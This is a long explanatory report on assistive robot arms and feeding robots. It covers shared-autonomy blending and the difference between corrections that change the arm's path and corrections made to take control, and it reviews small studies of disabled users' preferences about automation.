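# When users correct an assistive robot arm to have control, not to change its path

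## Assistive arms, shared autonomy and learning from corrections

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm, often fixed to a wheelchair, that a person with limited use of their own arms operates for everyday tasks such as picking up a phone, opening a door or bringing a drink to the mouth. Some of these arms move only when the user moves a joystick. Others do part or all of the moving by themselves, and the user can step in to correct what the arm was about to do. Users may make a correction because they think the arm is going wrong, or because they want to steer, whatever they think of its path. Engineers generally assume the first reason. The difference matters a lot for a robot that learns from its user, but the joystick signal can look the same in both cases.

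### The arms and their users

Much of the research uses the JACO, a wheelchair-mounted arm made by the Canadian company Kinova. It has six joints and a gripper, and people typically steer it with their wheelchair's joystick. *Control of a Wheelchair-Mounted 6DOF Assistive Robot With Chin and Finger Joysticks* (2022) lists stroke, spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles) among the conditions that leave people needing such an arm. In a German study of people with ALS, *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm* (2024), 79% of the 14 participants who had received a JACO used it to serve drinks and 64% to serve food, and most used it daily. The wheelchair users in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (2025) thought an arm was best suited to reaching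 for things, fetching them and pushing buttons, and less suited to personal care.

A feeding robot is an arm with a fork or spoon that picks up food and carries it to the user's mouth. *WAFFLE* (2025) estimates that around 3.5 million people in the United States need help with eating. One product on the market is the Obi, a table-top arm that scoops food out of its own bowls. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) describes tests in which people at The Virginia Home who need help with meals ate with an Obi. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system built from a JACO arm, a fork, a camera and a force sensor. The user taps a piece of food in the camera image on a phone or tablet. The arm skewers the food and waits, then moves to where the camera can see the user's face and brings the fork in a straight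 line to the mouth. A typical bite took between one and nearly two and a half minutes, depending on the user, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for someone without a disability.

### Mode switching

To put a gripper anywhere in reach and at any angle, an arm needs six directions of movement: forward and back, left and right, up and down, and three rotations. Opening and closing the gripper adds a seventh. Few people who need such an arm can work seven controls at once. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the devices they use instead, including tongue-operated joysticks, sensors that follow the head or eyes, and sip-and-puff devices, which are tubes the user sucks or blows through to send a signal. A head switch gives a single on-off signal, and a plain joystick covers two directions of movement.

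The usual way around this is mode switching. The joystick controls one group of movements at a time, and the user presses a button to switch to the next. Controlling seven movements takes at least three modes if the stick tilts along two axes and twists, or four if it only tilts. Pushing the stick forward may move the gripper forward, raise it, tip it up or open it, depending on the mode. Almost any input can replace the button. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), a man with quadriplegia steered a robot with his head and changed modes by clicking a mouse once, twice or three times, or by holding the click.

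Switching modes is slow. For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) interviewed three people who used a JACO at home every day. The users found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, and eating took so many movements that they often gave up and left it to a caregiver. The researchers then timed six able-bodied people who dialled a phone, poured water and unscrewed a jar with a similar arm. Changing modes took up 17.4% of the time, usually one to three seconds per switch, and the participants got no quicker at it over an average of more than a hundred switches.

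Nine years later, mode switching was still standard. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 11 non-disabled people do three kitchen tasks with a joystick and ordinary modes. The average run took 111.9 seconds and 11.1 mode switches. With redesigned modes, in which the user swings the gripper to point somewhere and then pushes the stick to go there, the average fell to 76.8 seconds and 7.4 switches. The gain is large, but users still stopped about seven times per task to change what the stick did. The participants had full use of their hands, so these times are a poor guide to how long the tasks take with a chin joystick or a breath tube.

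### Three ways of operating an arm

In direct teleoperation, the user commands every movement of the arm. In full autonomy, the user picks a goal, such as "bring me the cup", and the robot plans and carries out the whole movement. In shared autonomy, which lies between the two, the arm's movement combines the user's command with the robot's own.

There are many ways to combine them. Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms*, give the example of a pouring aid that keeps the mouth of the bottle over the glass while the user controls the tilt. Another common method, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, set out in their review, is a weighted average:

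output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

The assistance level α (alpha) is the robot's share of the combined command, where 0 means direct teleoperation and 1 means full autonomy.

Suppose the robot's command is to move forward at 10 centimetres per second, and the user pushes the joystick to go left at the same speed.

| α | Forward (cm/s) | Left (cm/s) | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
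| 0 | 0 | 10 | goes left, as the user steers |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | goes mostly left, drifting forward |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | goes diagonally |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | goes forward, bending slightly left |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | goes forward as if nobody had touched the stick |

At α = 0.5, the arm moves at about 7 centimetres per second, slower than either command, in a direction that matches neither the user's command nor the robot's plan. If the user had pulled straight back, the two commands would have cancelled and the arm would have stayed still.

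The assistance level can change from moment to moment. Many designs raise it as the robot becomes more certain of the user's goal. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three simpler rules. All three set α to 1 while the user leaves the controls alone. When the user gives a command, the first rule lowers α to 0, which gives the user full control, and the second lowers it to 0.5. The third sets α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the user's and robot's commands. When both steer the same way, α is 0.998 and the robot does nearly everything. At a right angle, as in the table, α is 0.5, and when the user steers directly against the robot, it is 0.002.

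Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can send the robot straight into an obstacle if the robot is going round it on the left and the user wants to pass it on the right.

### Blending with large pretrained policies

A robot's policy is the program that turns sensor readings into movements. Since 2025, several groups have used large pretrained models for the policy's half of the blend. Most are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output arm movements. They can attempt a wide range of household tasks without separate programming for each, but they often fail when objects are not where they were in the training data.

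Zhou and colleagues blended such a model with gamepad commands from able-bodied volunteers. When the real arm had to stack cups or take a pen out of a cup, the model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts and people steering alone succeeded in 34.5%. With the takeover rule, 77.4% of attempts succeeded, and people steered for less than half of the time.

Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, found a different ordering. Their model makes the large reaching movements, and the system asks the user to help when the gripper is about to grasp or release something, though the user can also step in at any other time. Seventeen able-bodied novices used it to rearrange objects on a table. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks, compared with 13.7% for the model with spoken commands only and 96.3% for a plain joystick. The joystick was also slightly faster, but the combined system required less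 effort, since users gave commands for only 56.5% of the time. The time limits may explain part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 seconds, while Song and colleagues allowed seven minutes for five subtasks, which gives a slow but careful operator time to finish.

*Assistron* also replaces the weighted average. It treats the joystick command as evidence of the movement the user intends and generates a whole new movement to fit, so it has no single α. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the work by time. The user starts steering, a pretrained model infers the likely goal in the background, and the robot asks whether the guess is right. If the user confirms it, the robot does the rest of that step alone. In the formula, this is a jump from α = 0 to α = 1.

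### Learning after delivery

Newer systems also keep learning from users' corrections once they are in use. For example, FEAST, a feeding robot that two people used at home for five days, changes its own program in response to spoken or typed preferences, according to the summary in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026). In *RoboPrompt* (2026), people steer a pretrained policy by drawing a line or marking a target point, and the steered runs then become training data.

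A robot arm can also learn from joystick corrections. The arm in *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) retrains after every use. When the user's command and the robot's point in clearly different directions, the arm pauses briefly, then follows the user if they persist. Afterwards, the software replaces the detour in the recording with a straight line from where the robot's faulty stretch began to where the user handed back control, and trains on that line as the path the arm should have taken.

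The researchers explicitly assume that someone who moves the arm to a new place believes the ideal path led directly there. This was reasonable in their study because they had deliberately set up obstacles that the training data did not cover, such as a shelf just above a cup. The arm bumped into the shelf, and people steered it down and away. The assumption may not hold in a kitchen where the arm was already doing fine.

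### The cup

In a hypothetical case, an arm is carrying a cup of water from a table to the person who asked for it. The robot has full control (α = 1). The path is good by all of its software's measures: the cup is upright, nothing is in the way, the speed is gentle, and the arm will stop where the user can reach the straw. Halfway there, the user takes the joystick and pushes it left.

The user may push to the left because they want a different path. Perhaps the cup is about to block the television, or the user would rather have it on the tray than at the mouth, and the software doesn't account for either. This is a path correction, and the push is evidence of where the cup should go.

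On the other reading, the user wants to bring the cup in themselves and has no objection to the path. This is a control-asserting correction. The user had to push the stick in some direction to start steering, so pushing it left may mean very little.

A path correction and a control-asserting correction can produce identical joystick signals, because the joystick transmits only a direction and a deflection. The user also can't easily tell how the robot interpreted the correction, since users cannot observe the robot's estimate of their goal (*Legible Shared Autonomy*, 2026). But the robot should respond differently to each. After a path correction, it should plan a new path further to the left (or to the tray), follow it, and probably use it again tomorrow. After a control-asserting correction, it should lower α, leave the steering to the user, and keep carrying cups the same way.

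The difference shows as soon as the user lets go of the joystick. Under all three of Zhou and colleagues' rules, α then returns to 1 and the robot resumes control. That suits someone who only wanted to nudge the cup sideways. But someone steering the cup all the way to its destination with an ordinary two-direction joystick has to let go for a second or two every so often to change modes, and the robot would take over each time.

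## What it means to correct a robot in order to have control

### The counterfactual test

A correction is control-asserting if the user would have stepped in even if the robot had been about to make exactly the same movement as the user. If the user would have let the robot carry on in that case, it is a path correction.

In the cup scene, suppose the user pushes the joystick left and brings the cup to the tray in a wide curve. Now suppose the robot had already planned to follow the same curve and stop over the tray. Someone who was worried about the television, or who wanted the cup on the tray, would have had no reason to touch the joystick, but someone who wanted to bring the cup in themselves would have used it anyway, and might have steered along the path the robot had planned.

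In this simple form, the test sometimes gives the wrong answer. Users can't see the robot's plan, so a user who wants the cup further left may push left just before the arm would have turned left by itself. This user pushes even though the robot already has the right plan, but cares only about the path. The test therefore has to imagine a user who knows what the robot is about to do.

Users also don't always make the movement they intend. With a two-direction joystick, a smooth rising diagonal can become a series of steps, with a pause at each one to change modes. A user who wanted the diagonal might well interrupt a robot that was about to move in the same steps. The robot's planned movement therefore has to be compared with the movement the user was trying to make.

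With both repairs, a correction is control-asserting if the user made it deliberately and would still have made it knowing that the robot was about to make the movement the user wanted. A robot can't test this directly because it observes only the push that happened, so any detection method has to estimate whether both conditions hold.

### Other reasons for moving the joystick

A change of target counts as a path correction. Suppose the user asks the arm to bring a cup to their mouth, but then the phone rings and they redirect the arm to the tray. They would have left the arm alone if it had already been heading there. But the robot made no mistake, and its original path is still right for the next time the user wants to drink. A robot that learns from corrections would be wrong to treat a change of mind as a complaint about the route.

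Distrust is harder to tell from a wish to steer. Someone who once saw the arm spill water on a laptop may take over whenever it goes near the desk, even when it is doing nothing wrong. If they knew for certain that the arm would avoid the laptop by the route they would have chosen, they would let it move on its own. In practice nobody has that certainty, so a distrustful user and a user who likes steering can behave alike for months. A long run of safe deliveries might reassure the distrustful user enough to stop taking over, but it gives the user who likes steering no reason to stop.

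New users often nudge the joystick just to learn how the arm responds, and they stop once they know. They might do this even if they knew the arm was about to move the same way, so the nudge would look like an attempt to assert control. To rule out this case, the imagined user should also know how the arm responds to the joystick.

Finally, a muscle spasm can push the stick regardless of what the robot is planning, so the definition includes the word "deliberately". If the robot mistook a spasm for a wish to steer and lowered its assistance level to 0, nobody would be steering the cup.

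| Why the stick moved | Would it have moved if the user had known that the robot planned the same movement? | What would have made the push unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| The user wanted a different route, speed or final pose | No | A path that suited the user |
| The user changed their mind about the target | No | A path to the new target |
| The user did not trust the robot | No | Certainty about what the robot would do |
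| The user was trying the robot out | Perhaps, until the user knew how the arm responds | Familiarity with the arm |
| The user had a spasm | Yes | Nothing the robot could have planned |
| The user wanted to steer or decide | Yes | Having control already |

### Deciding and carrying out

People who want control may want to choose what happens, to do it with their own hands, or both. Research on long-term care calls making one's own decisions "decisional autonomy" and carrying them out "executional autonomy". A nursing home resident who cannot lift a cup may have little executional autonomy over drinking but still decide what to drink and when. The terms go back to Collopy's 1988 analysis, and *An account of personal autonomy for people living with dementia* (2026) still treats the two as separate parts of autonomy, along with authenticity.

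*How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes* (Van Loon, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both from the Netherlands. A researcher observed each of 17 residents for about three hours. One woman used her one good hand to put on her jewellery, lipstick and blusher, and picked one of her three perfumes. Another resident had a nurse do her hair, but asked whether it was properly combed at the neck and then told the nurse what to fetch from the bedside table. A third left the choice of clothes to a daughter who visited every day. All three had some control over how they looked, though only the first did the work herself.

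The researchers also saw a resident correct a nurse. The resident said she felt unwell and wanted to stay in bed, but the nurse had planned a shower and began putting slippers on her. The resident kicked one away, then kicked it away again after the nurse put it on her anyway. Her correction was forceful, but it fails the counterfactual test. If the nurse had been about to leave her in bed, there would have been no slipper to kick away. She was objecting to what was about to happen, and nothing suggests that she wanted to put on the slippers herself.

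Disability activists and scholars have long argued that independence mainly means making one's own decisions. They say a person is independent if help comes when and how they want it, no matter who does the task. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 5* (2017), likewise warned against equating independent living with the ability to carry out daily activities alone. A 1979 definition, reported in *Living With Polio*, gives more weight to doing tasks oneself. It defines independent living as control over one's life with minimal reliance on others, both in making decisions and in performing everyday activities.

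Lili, Sunnerhagen and colleagues (2024), in *Participation and autonomy, independence in activities of daily living*, make a similar distinction. They define independence as being able to perform daily activities with little or no help, and autonomy as being able to choose how, when and by what means the activities get done. In their study, 25 Swedish adults with spinal cord injuries answered a questionnaire about their chances of doing activities the way they wanted, "either by myself or others". Someone with excellent helpers could therefore report full autonomy without physically doing any of the activities. Even so, participants who could do more of their own self-care reported more autonomy indoors (r = 0.72), as did those who took less time to drink from a glass (r = 0.63).

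These correlations can't show that people value doing things themselves. Someone who needs help may have less say simply because helpers come late or do things differently from how that person would like. But some people clearly do want to do the work themselves, even when it is harder. *Adaptation Strategies in Students with Motor Functional Diversity* quotes a student called Eric, who gets around with a walker and splints. He admits that everything takes more effort that way, but he prefers complexity to comfort.

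A robot arm can take over execution and leave the decisions to the user. The assistance level α describes only who moves the arm. At α = 1, the robot does all the steering, but a user who chose the drink, the moment and where to put the cup has still made every decision that mattered to them.

Users can assert control over an arm by steering it or by deciding what it does. In the cup scene, the user wants to steer. In another case, a user is about to ask for water when the robot guesses this and reaches for the glass. The user presses stop, then asks for water. This correction passes the counterfactual test because the robot was already doing what the user then asked for, but the user wanted to make the decision, not to steer. If the robot responded by lowering α, the user would have to do several minutes of unwanted joystick work. The robot should have waited for the request or asked first,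 as CASPER does when it has a guess about the user's goal.

Van Loon and colleagues recommend that nursing home staff talk with each resident about which activities they prefer to do alone, and be careful not to take over when the resident doesn't want it. The same person may want to eat without help but be glad to have someone else do the laundry, so a robot could not apply a preference about one task to every other task.

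### Feeling in control and judging that one is

Psychologists call the experience of causing and directing events the sense of agency. A leading explanation is the comparator model, in which a person who acts compares the outcome they expected with what happens. The person feels that they caused the outcome if the two match, and this feeling weakens if they differ noticeably. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) applies this model to a robot arm.

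Collier and colleagues suggest that joystick users expect the arm to go where they push, whatever the assistance level. They measure the mismatch as the angle between the user's command and the movement the arm makes:

θ = arctan2(|output × user|, output · user)

Here × and · are the cross and dot products of the two velocity vectors. θ is 0° when the arm moves in the direction the user pushes and 180° when it moves the opposite way. Suppose again that the user pushes left while the robot's command is forward at the same speed. Then θ is 14° at α = 0.2, 45° at α = 0.5, and 90° at α = 1. If both commands are to the left, θ is 0° at every assistance level.

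The comparator model suggests one reason why someone might take over from a robot that is doing well. While the robot carries the cup by itself, the user gives no command and so has no expected result to compare with what happens. Pushing the joystick creates that expectation, and if the arm moves as expected, the user feels in control. In the study by Collier and colleagues, participants' sense of agency did fall as the assistance level rose, though the researchers caution that their 24 participants came from a broad population and that disabled people may experience agency differently.

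But the model covers only part of what control means. Collier and colleagues distinguish the feeling of agency, which is immediate and implicit, from the judgement of agency, which is a person's explicit view of whether they were in control. Researchers often measure the feeling by asking people to estimate the delay between their input and the movement that follows, because people tend to underestimate the delay when they caused the movement. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people directly. Collier and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

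A user can feel in control of the arm without controlling it. For example, if the joystick's cable has come loose, the user might move the stick to steer the cup to the tray while the robot happens to follow the same path. The mismatch is zero throughout, so the comparator model predicts a strong feeling of control. When the user notices the loose cable, they will probably judge that they had no control. A user who only wants the feeling might be content with this arm as long as the coincidence lasts and they don't find out about the cable, but a user who wants to be the one steering would object. Both would pass the counterfactual test, since both would reach for the stick even if they knew that the robot would take the same path. The test therefore identifies users who want control, but it doesn't distinguish those who want the feeling from those who want to steer.

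### Speed, practice and prevention

Some users care about only one aspect of a movement. Suppose a user slows the arm as the cup nears their face. If they want a gentler approach, this is a path correction, because a path includes its speed and the user would have left a slower arm alone. But the user may instead want to control the speed at every moment, so that they can pause for breath, even if the robot would have slowed down and paused at all the same points. The correction then asserts control over speed and leaves the route to the robot.

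A robot can give the user control over one aspect of its movement but not another. Collier and colleagues' arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick, and the push normally set its speed. Only the direction depended on α. At α = 1, the robot set the direction and the participant set the speed, which satisfies someone who wants to control the speed but frustrates someone who wants to steer. The test therefore works best when applied separately to each aspect of the movement that a user could control.

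A user might also steer the cup to keep up a skill. They may be recovering some use of a hand, or they may worry that they will forget how to drive the arm and be stuck when its camera fails. This correction is control-asserting because they would take the joystick even if the robot had planned the same path, since watching the robot gives them no practice.

This case counts even though the user values the skill and wants control only as a means to it. The definition leaves open why someone wants control and requires only that the robot can't give them what they want by making the movement for them. A user who steers for fun, or to show a grandchild how the arm works, also counts. A user who is trying out the arm differs from all of these because they only need to find out how it responds, whereas practice requires steering it.

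A user who takes over to prevent a mistake seems at first to be asserting control too, and *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) classifies such takeovers that way. The study looked at AI agents that click and type on websites. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with an agent in their browser, such as looking up a flight or the price of a car. The researchers set half of the tasks, and the participants came up with the other half. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

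Guo and colleagues used the participants' comments to identify three broad reasons for stepping in. People corrected errors, such as the agent clicking the wrong thing or getting stuck in a loop. They stepped in when the agent went against their preferences, which they often hadn't spelled out until they saw this happen. And they helped when a website was too complicated for the agent. This last group includes awkward menus, pages that failed to load, and "manual takeover for control". The researchers describe this takeover as stopping the agent in advance to avoid mistakes, especially irreversible ones, and particularly in tasks that the user has already had to repeat because of errors.

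As described, these takeovers fail the counterfactual test, because a user who knew that the agent was about to click the right buttons would have no mistake to prevent. They count as cases of distrust, which was reasonable because the agent had often failed at the same task before. But they fail the test only because the imagined user knows the agent's plan. The actual participants could not be sure what the agent would do several steps later, so they would have stopped a perfect agent too.

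People may make some preventive takeovers partly because they want control, a motive the description leaves out. Someone who is certain that the agent has filled in everything correctly may still insist on pressing the button for a large payment, because they want to be the one who commits the money. That takeover would pass the test. An arm user might feel the same about bringing a hot drink to their own lips.

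None of the three reasons covers people who simply wanted to do the task themselves, but this is only weak evidence that such people are rare. The participants were in their twenties, already familiar with AI agents, and mostly looking up information, a chore few people would mind handing over. Someone who has relied on others for every drink since an injury may feel differently about steering a cup.

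Guo and colleagues also grouped the participants by when they stepped in and whether they gave control back. One group rarely intervened, but when they did, they usually stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. A person who wants control might behave this way, but so might a person who has lost patience with the agent. The group's recordings contained only 11 steps at which anyone intervened, which is too few to say much about the group's motives.

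### Mixed motives

Many corrections have more than one motive. A user may want the cup further left and also enjoy steering, and either reason alone would make them take the stick. They would have stepped in even if the robot had planned the path they wanted, so the correction passes the test, but the robot's path was still wrong for them. Passing the test therefore shows that the user wanted control, but not whether they also wanted a different path.

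To find out whether the user also wanted a different path, one can ask whether they would have requested one if the robot had kept the steering and offered to take any path they named. A user who answers yes to both this question and the previous one has made a path correction and a control-asserting correction with a single push. The robot should then hand over the steering and change the path it takes when it next carries a cup alone.

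In the opposite mixed case, a user may mildly dislike the path and mildly enjoy steering, with neither reason enough on its own to prompt a correction. If the robot had planned the better path, the user would not have corrected it, so the correction fails the test, even though it would not have happened without the wish to steer.

Cases like these suggest treating control-assertion as a matter of degree. Over many deliveries, one could compare how often a user steps in when the robot takes its usual path and when they know it will take the path they prefer. Suppose the user steps in on 8 out of 10 deliveries with the usual path and 6 out of 10 with the preferred one. If every delivery corrected on the preferred path would also have been corrected on the usual path, then three quarters of the corrections on the usual path would have happened on the preferred path too. This fraction describes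 the user's habits in one kind of task, and can't be used to tell for certain why the user made any particular correction.

Motives can also change within a single correction. The user may push the stick left because the cup is about to block the television, find that the arm handles well, and steer it all the way to the tray. The first second was a path correction, but once the cup was clear of the screen, the user had nothing left to fix and kept steering to have control.

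## What disabled users of robot arms and feeding robots preferred

Only the people who would depend on these arms can show whether they want to steer them. Yet Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, note that nearly half of the user studies on physically assistive robots include nobody with the relevant disability. For a wheelchair user, a trip to a laboratory can mean booking a caregiver and a suitable vehicle, and rescheduling meals and medicines. The studies that do include disabled people are small and differ in what they let participants control, so it matters what the participants in each study tried.

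### Ten people with spinal cord injuries

The best-known result comes from a Florida study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010). Kim, Hazlett and colleagues recruited ten people with spinal cord injuries, who were on average 41 years old and nearly 17 years past the injury. Most could not pick up any of the six test objects without help. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups, which used the same arm in different ways.

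The manual group moved the gripper with a separate command for each direction and each rotation. The automatic group clicked on an object in the gripper camera's picture, and the arm moved to the object and grasped it. Most participants used a trackball and a large push-button, and one used speech. Everyone had a one- to two-hour session each week for three weeks. They fetched household objects from two shelves, one at countertop height and one near the floor, and brought them to a marked spot.

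Afterwards, an occupational therapist gave each participant a questionnaire about the arm's effect on their independence, quality of life and well-being. Scores run from −3 (the worst possible effect) to +3 (the best).

| Subscale | Manual group: mean (standard deviation) | Automatic group: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 (0.45) | 1.97 (0.60) |
| Adaptability | 2.70 (0.22) | 2.13 (0.81) |
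| Self-esteem | 1.70 (0.29) | 1.90 (0.77) |
| Overall | 2.19 (0.22) | 2.00 (0.67) |

The manual group scored 0.19 points higher than the automatic group on a scale that spans six points. Kim and colleagues report no significance test for this gap. With five people in each group and scores this spread out, chance would produce a gap at least as large more than half the time. The whole gap comes from the adaptability subscale. The other two subscales together average about 1.94 in both groups, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem, where one might expect steering to help most.

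Both groups gave high scores, probably because either mode of the arm let them do something they could not do before. Each participant used only one mode, so no one compared the two.

In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were less satisfied (r = −0.90), and people who took longer seemed to be less satisfied too (r = −0.70, not significant). Both correlations were weaker in the manual group (r = −0.30 for clicks and −0.10 for time). Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate their own poor performance better than the robot's.

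They may be right, but each correlation is based on only about five people. The manual group's scores were also so close together that there was little variation for performance to explain. Where the automatic arm worked best, its users were about as satisfied as the manual group. A dislike of unreliable robots therefore explains the pattern at least as well as a dislike of giving up control.

The exit interviews are better evidence about control than the scores. Participants thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy, but they said they were satisfied with being in charge in the manual mode. This suggests that some of them valued control, though they had not tried the alternative to manual mode on the same tasks.

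The two published versions of the study differ on speed. In 2010, the researchers described the automatic mode as quicker and easier. The manual group had particular trouble with the low shelf, where the gripper blocked the camera's view and some users confused one kind of rotation with another. The journal version, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), reports that both modes took about the same time by the end of the study, but that the automatic mode still required significantly less effort. The manual group had become much faster with practice, while the automatic group had mainly become more consistent. The evidence that automation saved effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saved time.

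### How the result became a preference for manual control

Kim and colleagues already state the result more strongly in the conclusion of their 2010 paper than in its abstract. They write in the abstract only that automatic operation did not lead to better satisfaction, but in the conclusion that users perceived the manual mode to be better.

Rupp and Behal (2022) made a stronger claim in *Cyber Human Interaction*, writing that "users preferred manually controlling the robot instead". Behal was one of the original researchers. The chapter also describes complete automation as the most efficient method, although it reports no significant difference in average completion time between the groups.

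Other researchers have described the satisfaction result in stronger terms. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, cite the study for "significantly higher satisfaction" in the manual group. Pascher (2024), in *An Interaction Design for AI-enhanced Assistive Human-Robot Collaboration*, calls satisfaction in that group "markedly higher". Neither the study's conference paper nor the abstract of its journal version reports a significant difference in satisfaction. Kronhardt and colleagues, including Pascher, had summarized the study more accurately a year earlier, writing that automation reduced effort but made no significant difference to satisfaction.

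Collier and colleagues correctly report that the manual group had the higher mean. But they describe the participants as comparing manual and automatic control over three weeks, which makes a difference between two groups sound like the participants' choice.

The study supports a weaker claim, that people who had to do much more work to operate the arm were about as satisfied as people who clicked and watched. If satisfaction depended only on ease of use, the automatic group should have been more satisfied. But with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for either mode.

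### Twelve people who tried both

*Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (2025) comes closer to testing what people prefer. Researchers in Pittsburgh had 12 power wheelchair users, all new to robot arms, do two kitchen tasks in both a manual and a shared mode. Getting a drink took six steps, from opening a cabinet to putting the cup back on the table, and making popcorn took ten.

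In the manual mode, participants steered the arm by joystick, with ordinary mode switching. In the shared mode, they steered it roughly towards an object until a circle appeared over the object on a touchscreen. When they tapped the circle, the arm made the fine movements, such as lining up the cup with the water dispenser, and then returned control to the participant.

The shared mode was faster and more successful, and participants rated it as significantly less work. Yet only six preferred it, while five preferred the manual joystick and one had no preference. Usability ratings did not differ significantly between the two modes.

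These participants had used both modes and said which they preferred, so their answers are better evidence than the Florida study's that people don't always want the faster and easier mode. Some of the five may have done better with the joystick than the averages suggest, but as a group the participants did not choose by speed or effort alone.

The order of the trials may have influenced the result. For each task, participants did two runs in the shared mode and then two in the manual mode. They already knew the task when they started the manual runs, which should have helped the manual mode. They had also used the manual mode most recently when the interviewer asked which they preferred.

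There were also too few participants to show how common each preference is. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a difference in completion time. Six of the 11 participants preferred the shared mode, which is statistically compatible with anywhere from about a quarter to just over four fifths of such users preferring it.

The setting may have mattered as well. In a questionnaire about technology, participants generally said they enjoyed the challenge of figuring things out. Someone who enjoys figuring out a joystick during a laboratory visit may feel differently about it at home, when they are thirsty and have already done the same task four times that day.

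Those who preferred the shared mode still drove the large movements and decided when the arm should act by itself. Nobody in the study tried an arm that did the whole task alone, so the results show only how people felt about doing less of the steering.

### Who decides how the robot feeds you

Steering a robot arm can be especially slow, even impractical, when the task is eating an ordinary meal. One participant in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) had access to a Kinova arm with no automatic functions. He estimated that he would need about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit with it and bring it to his mouth. Trials with the researchers' robot took 1.5 minutes on average. His estimate wasn't timed, but he was an expert user of the kind of switch interface that many people with severe paralysis rely on.

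Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared ways of dividing decisions between the user and a feeding robot. After the user picked a piece of fruit, either the user or the robot chose whether to skewer it straight down or at an angle, when to bring it to the mouth, and whether to hold the fork level or tilted. In what the researchers call the low-autonomy version, the user made all three choices. In each of the three partial-autonomy versions, the robot made one of them. The robot planned and carried out every movement in all four versions, so in this report's terms the assistance level was 1 throughout.

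Ten people with limited mobility tried the robot in person, and eight others watched videos of an actor using it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between autonomy levels in either group. They write that more autonomy is not always better, meaning that participants showed no clear preference for letting the robot make one more decision. They did not find that people wanted to make more of the decisions themselves.

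Collier and colleagues later described the participants as tending to prefer the versions that took more effort and gave them more control. The trend was not significant, and some ratings were in the opposite direction. The people who watched the videos rated their attitude towards the low-autonomy version 3.71 on average, while the partial-autonomy versions scored between 3.93 and 4.14 when the robot made no mistakes.

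The design also gave the user's choices an advantage. The researchers made sure that any choice the user made would work, and they put deliberate errors only into trials in which the robot made a decision. They acknowledge that real users can choose badly too. Even with this advantage, users did not clearly prefer the low-autonomy version.

Participants were fairly tolerant of mistakes. On average, they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making an error in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. None of them noticed when the robot waited five seconds too long after they opened their mouths.

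The six participants with more severe impairments gave higher ratings for control over the meal, and for the effort it took, than the four with milder ones. They also found the robot more useful. The researchers found no significant evidence that these gaps depended on which version people were rating, so the gaps don't show who wants more automation. The more severely impaired participants may have been more pleased to have a feeding robot at all, and the others may have expected more of it.

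One participant, paralysed by an injury at the very top of the spinal cord, disliked being asked about each step. This person wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed, because "everyone feeds themselves in life at different speeds". The same participant said that every little thing they could do on their own was very important to them, and that feeding was a huge thing. For this participant, eating on their own did not require steering the fork or choosing its angle.

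The comment doesn't show whether this participant preferred one speed, which the robot could learn, or wanted to keep adjusting the speed while eating.

Another participant, with milder limitations, thought the autonomous mode was better for most things unless something went wrong. If the robot failed to pick up food, he wanted it to ask him how to proceed.

### How much automation people asked for

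Goldau and colleagues asked 24 wheelchair users, aged 19 to 68, how much automation they would like. They recruited them at a rehabilitation and care trade fair in Düsseldorf, where they had set up a JACO arm. Twenty had limited use of their arms and hands, and three had none. Fourteen had never tried an assistive arm.

Participants used the arm to take an object from a shelf and put it in a basket. At each stage, the software suggested directions of movement that were likely to be useful and showed them as arrows on smart glasses. Some of these directions combined several ordinary joystick movements into one. The participant picked one of the suggested directions and controlled all of the arm's movement along it, using head movements, a joystick or buttons.

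Afterwards, participants rated how much automation they would prefer, on a scale where 10 meant a robot that does everything itself. (The researchers give the bottom of the scale as both 0 and 1.) The most common answer was 5. The other answers were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest ones. Participants agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential, given their physical limitations, but they were reluctant about complete automation because they wanted to stay independent of technical devices.

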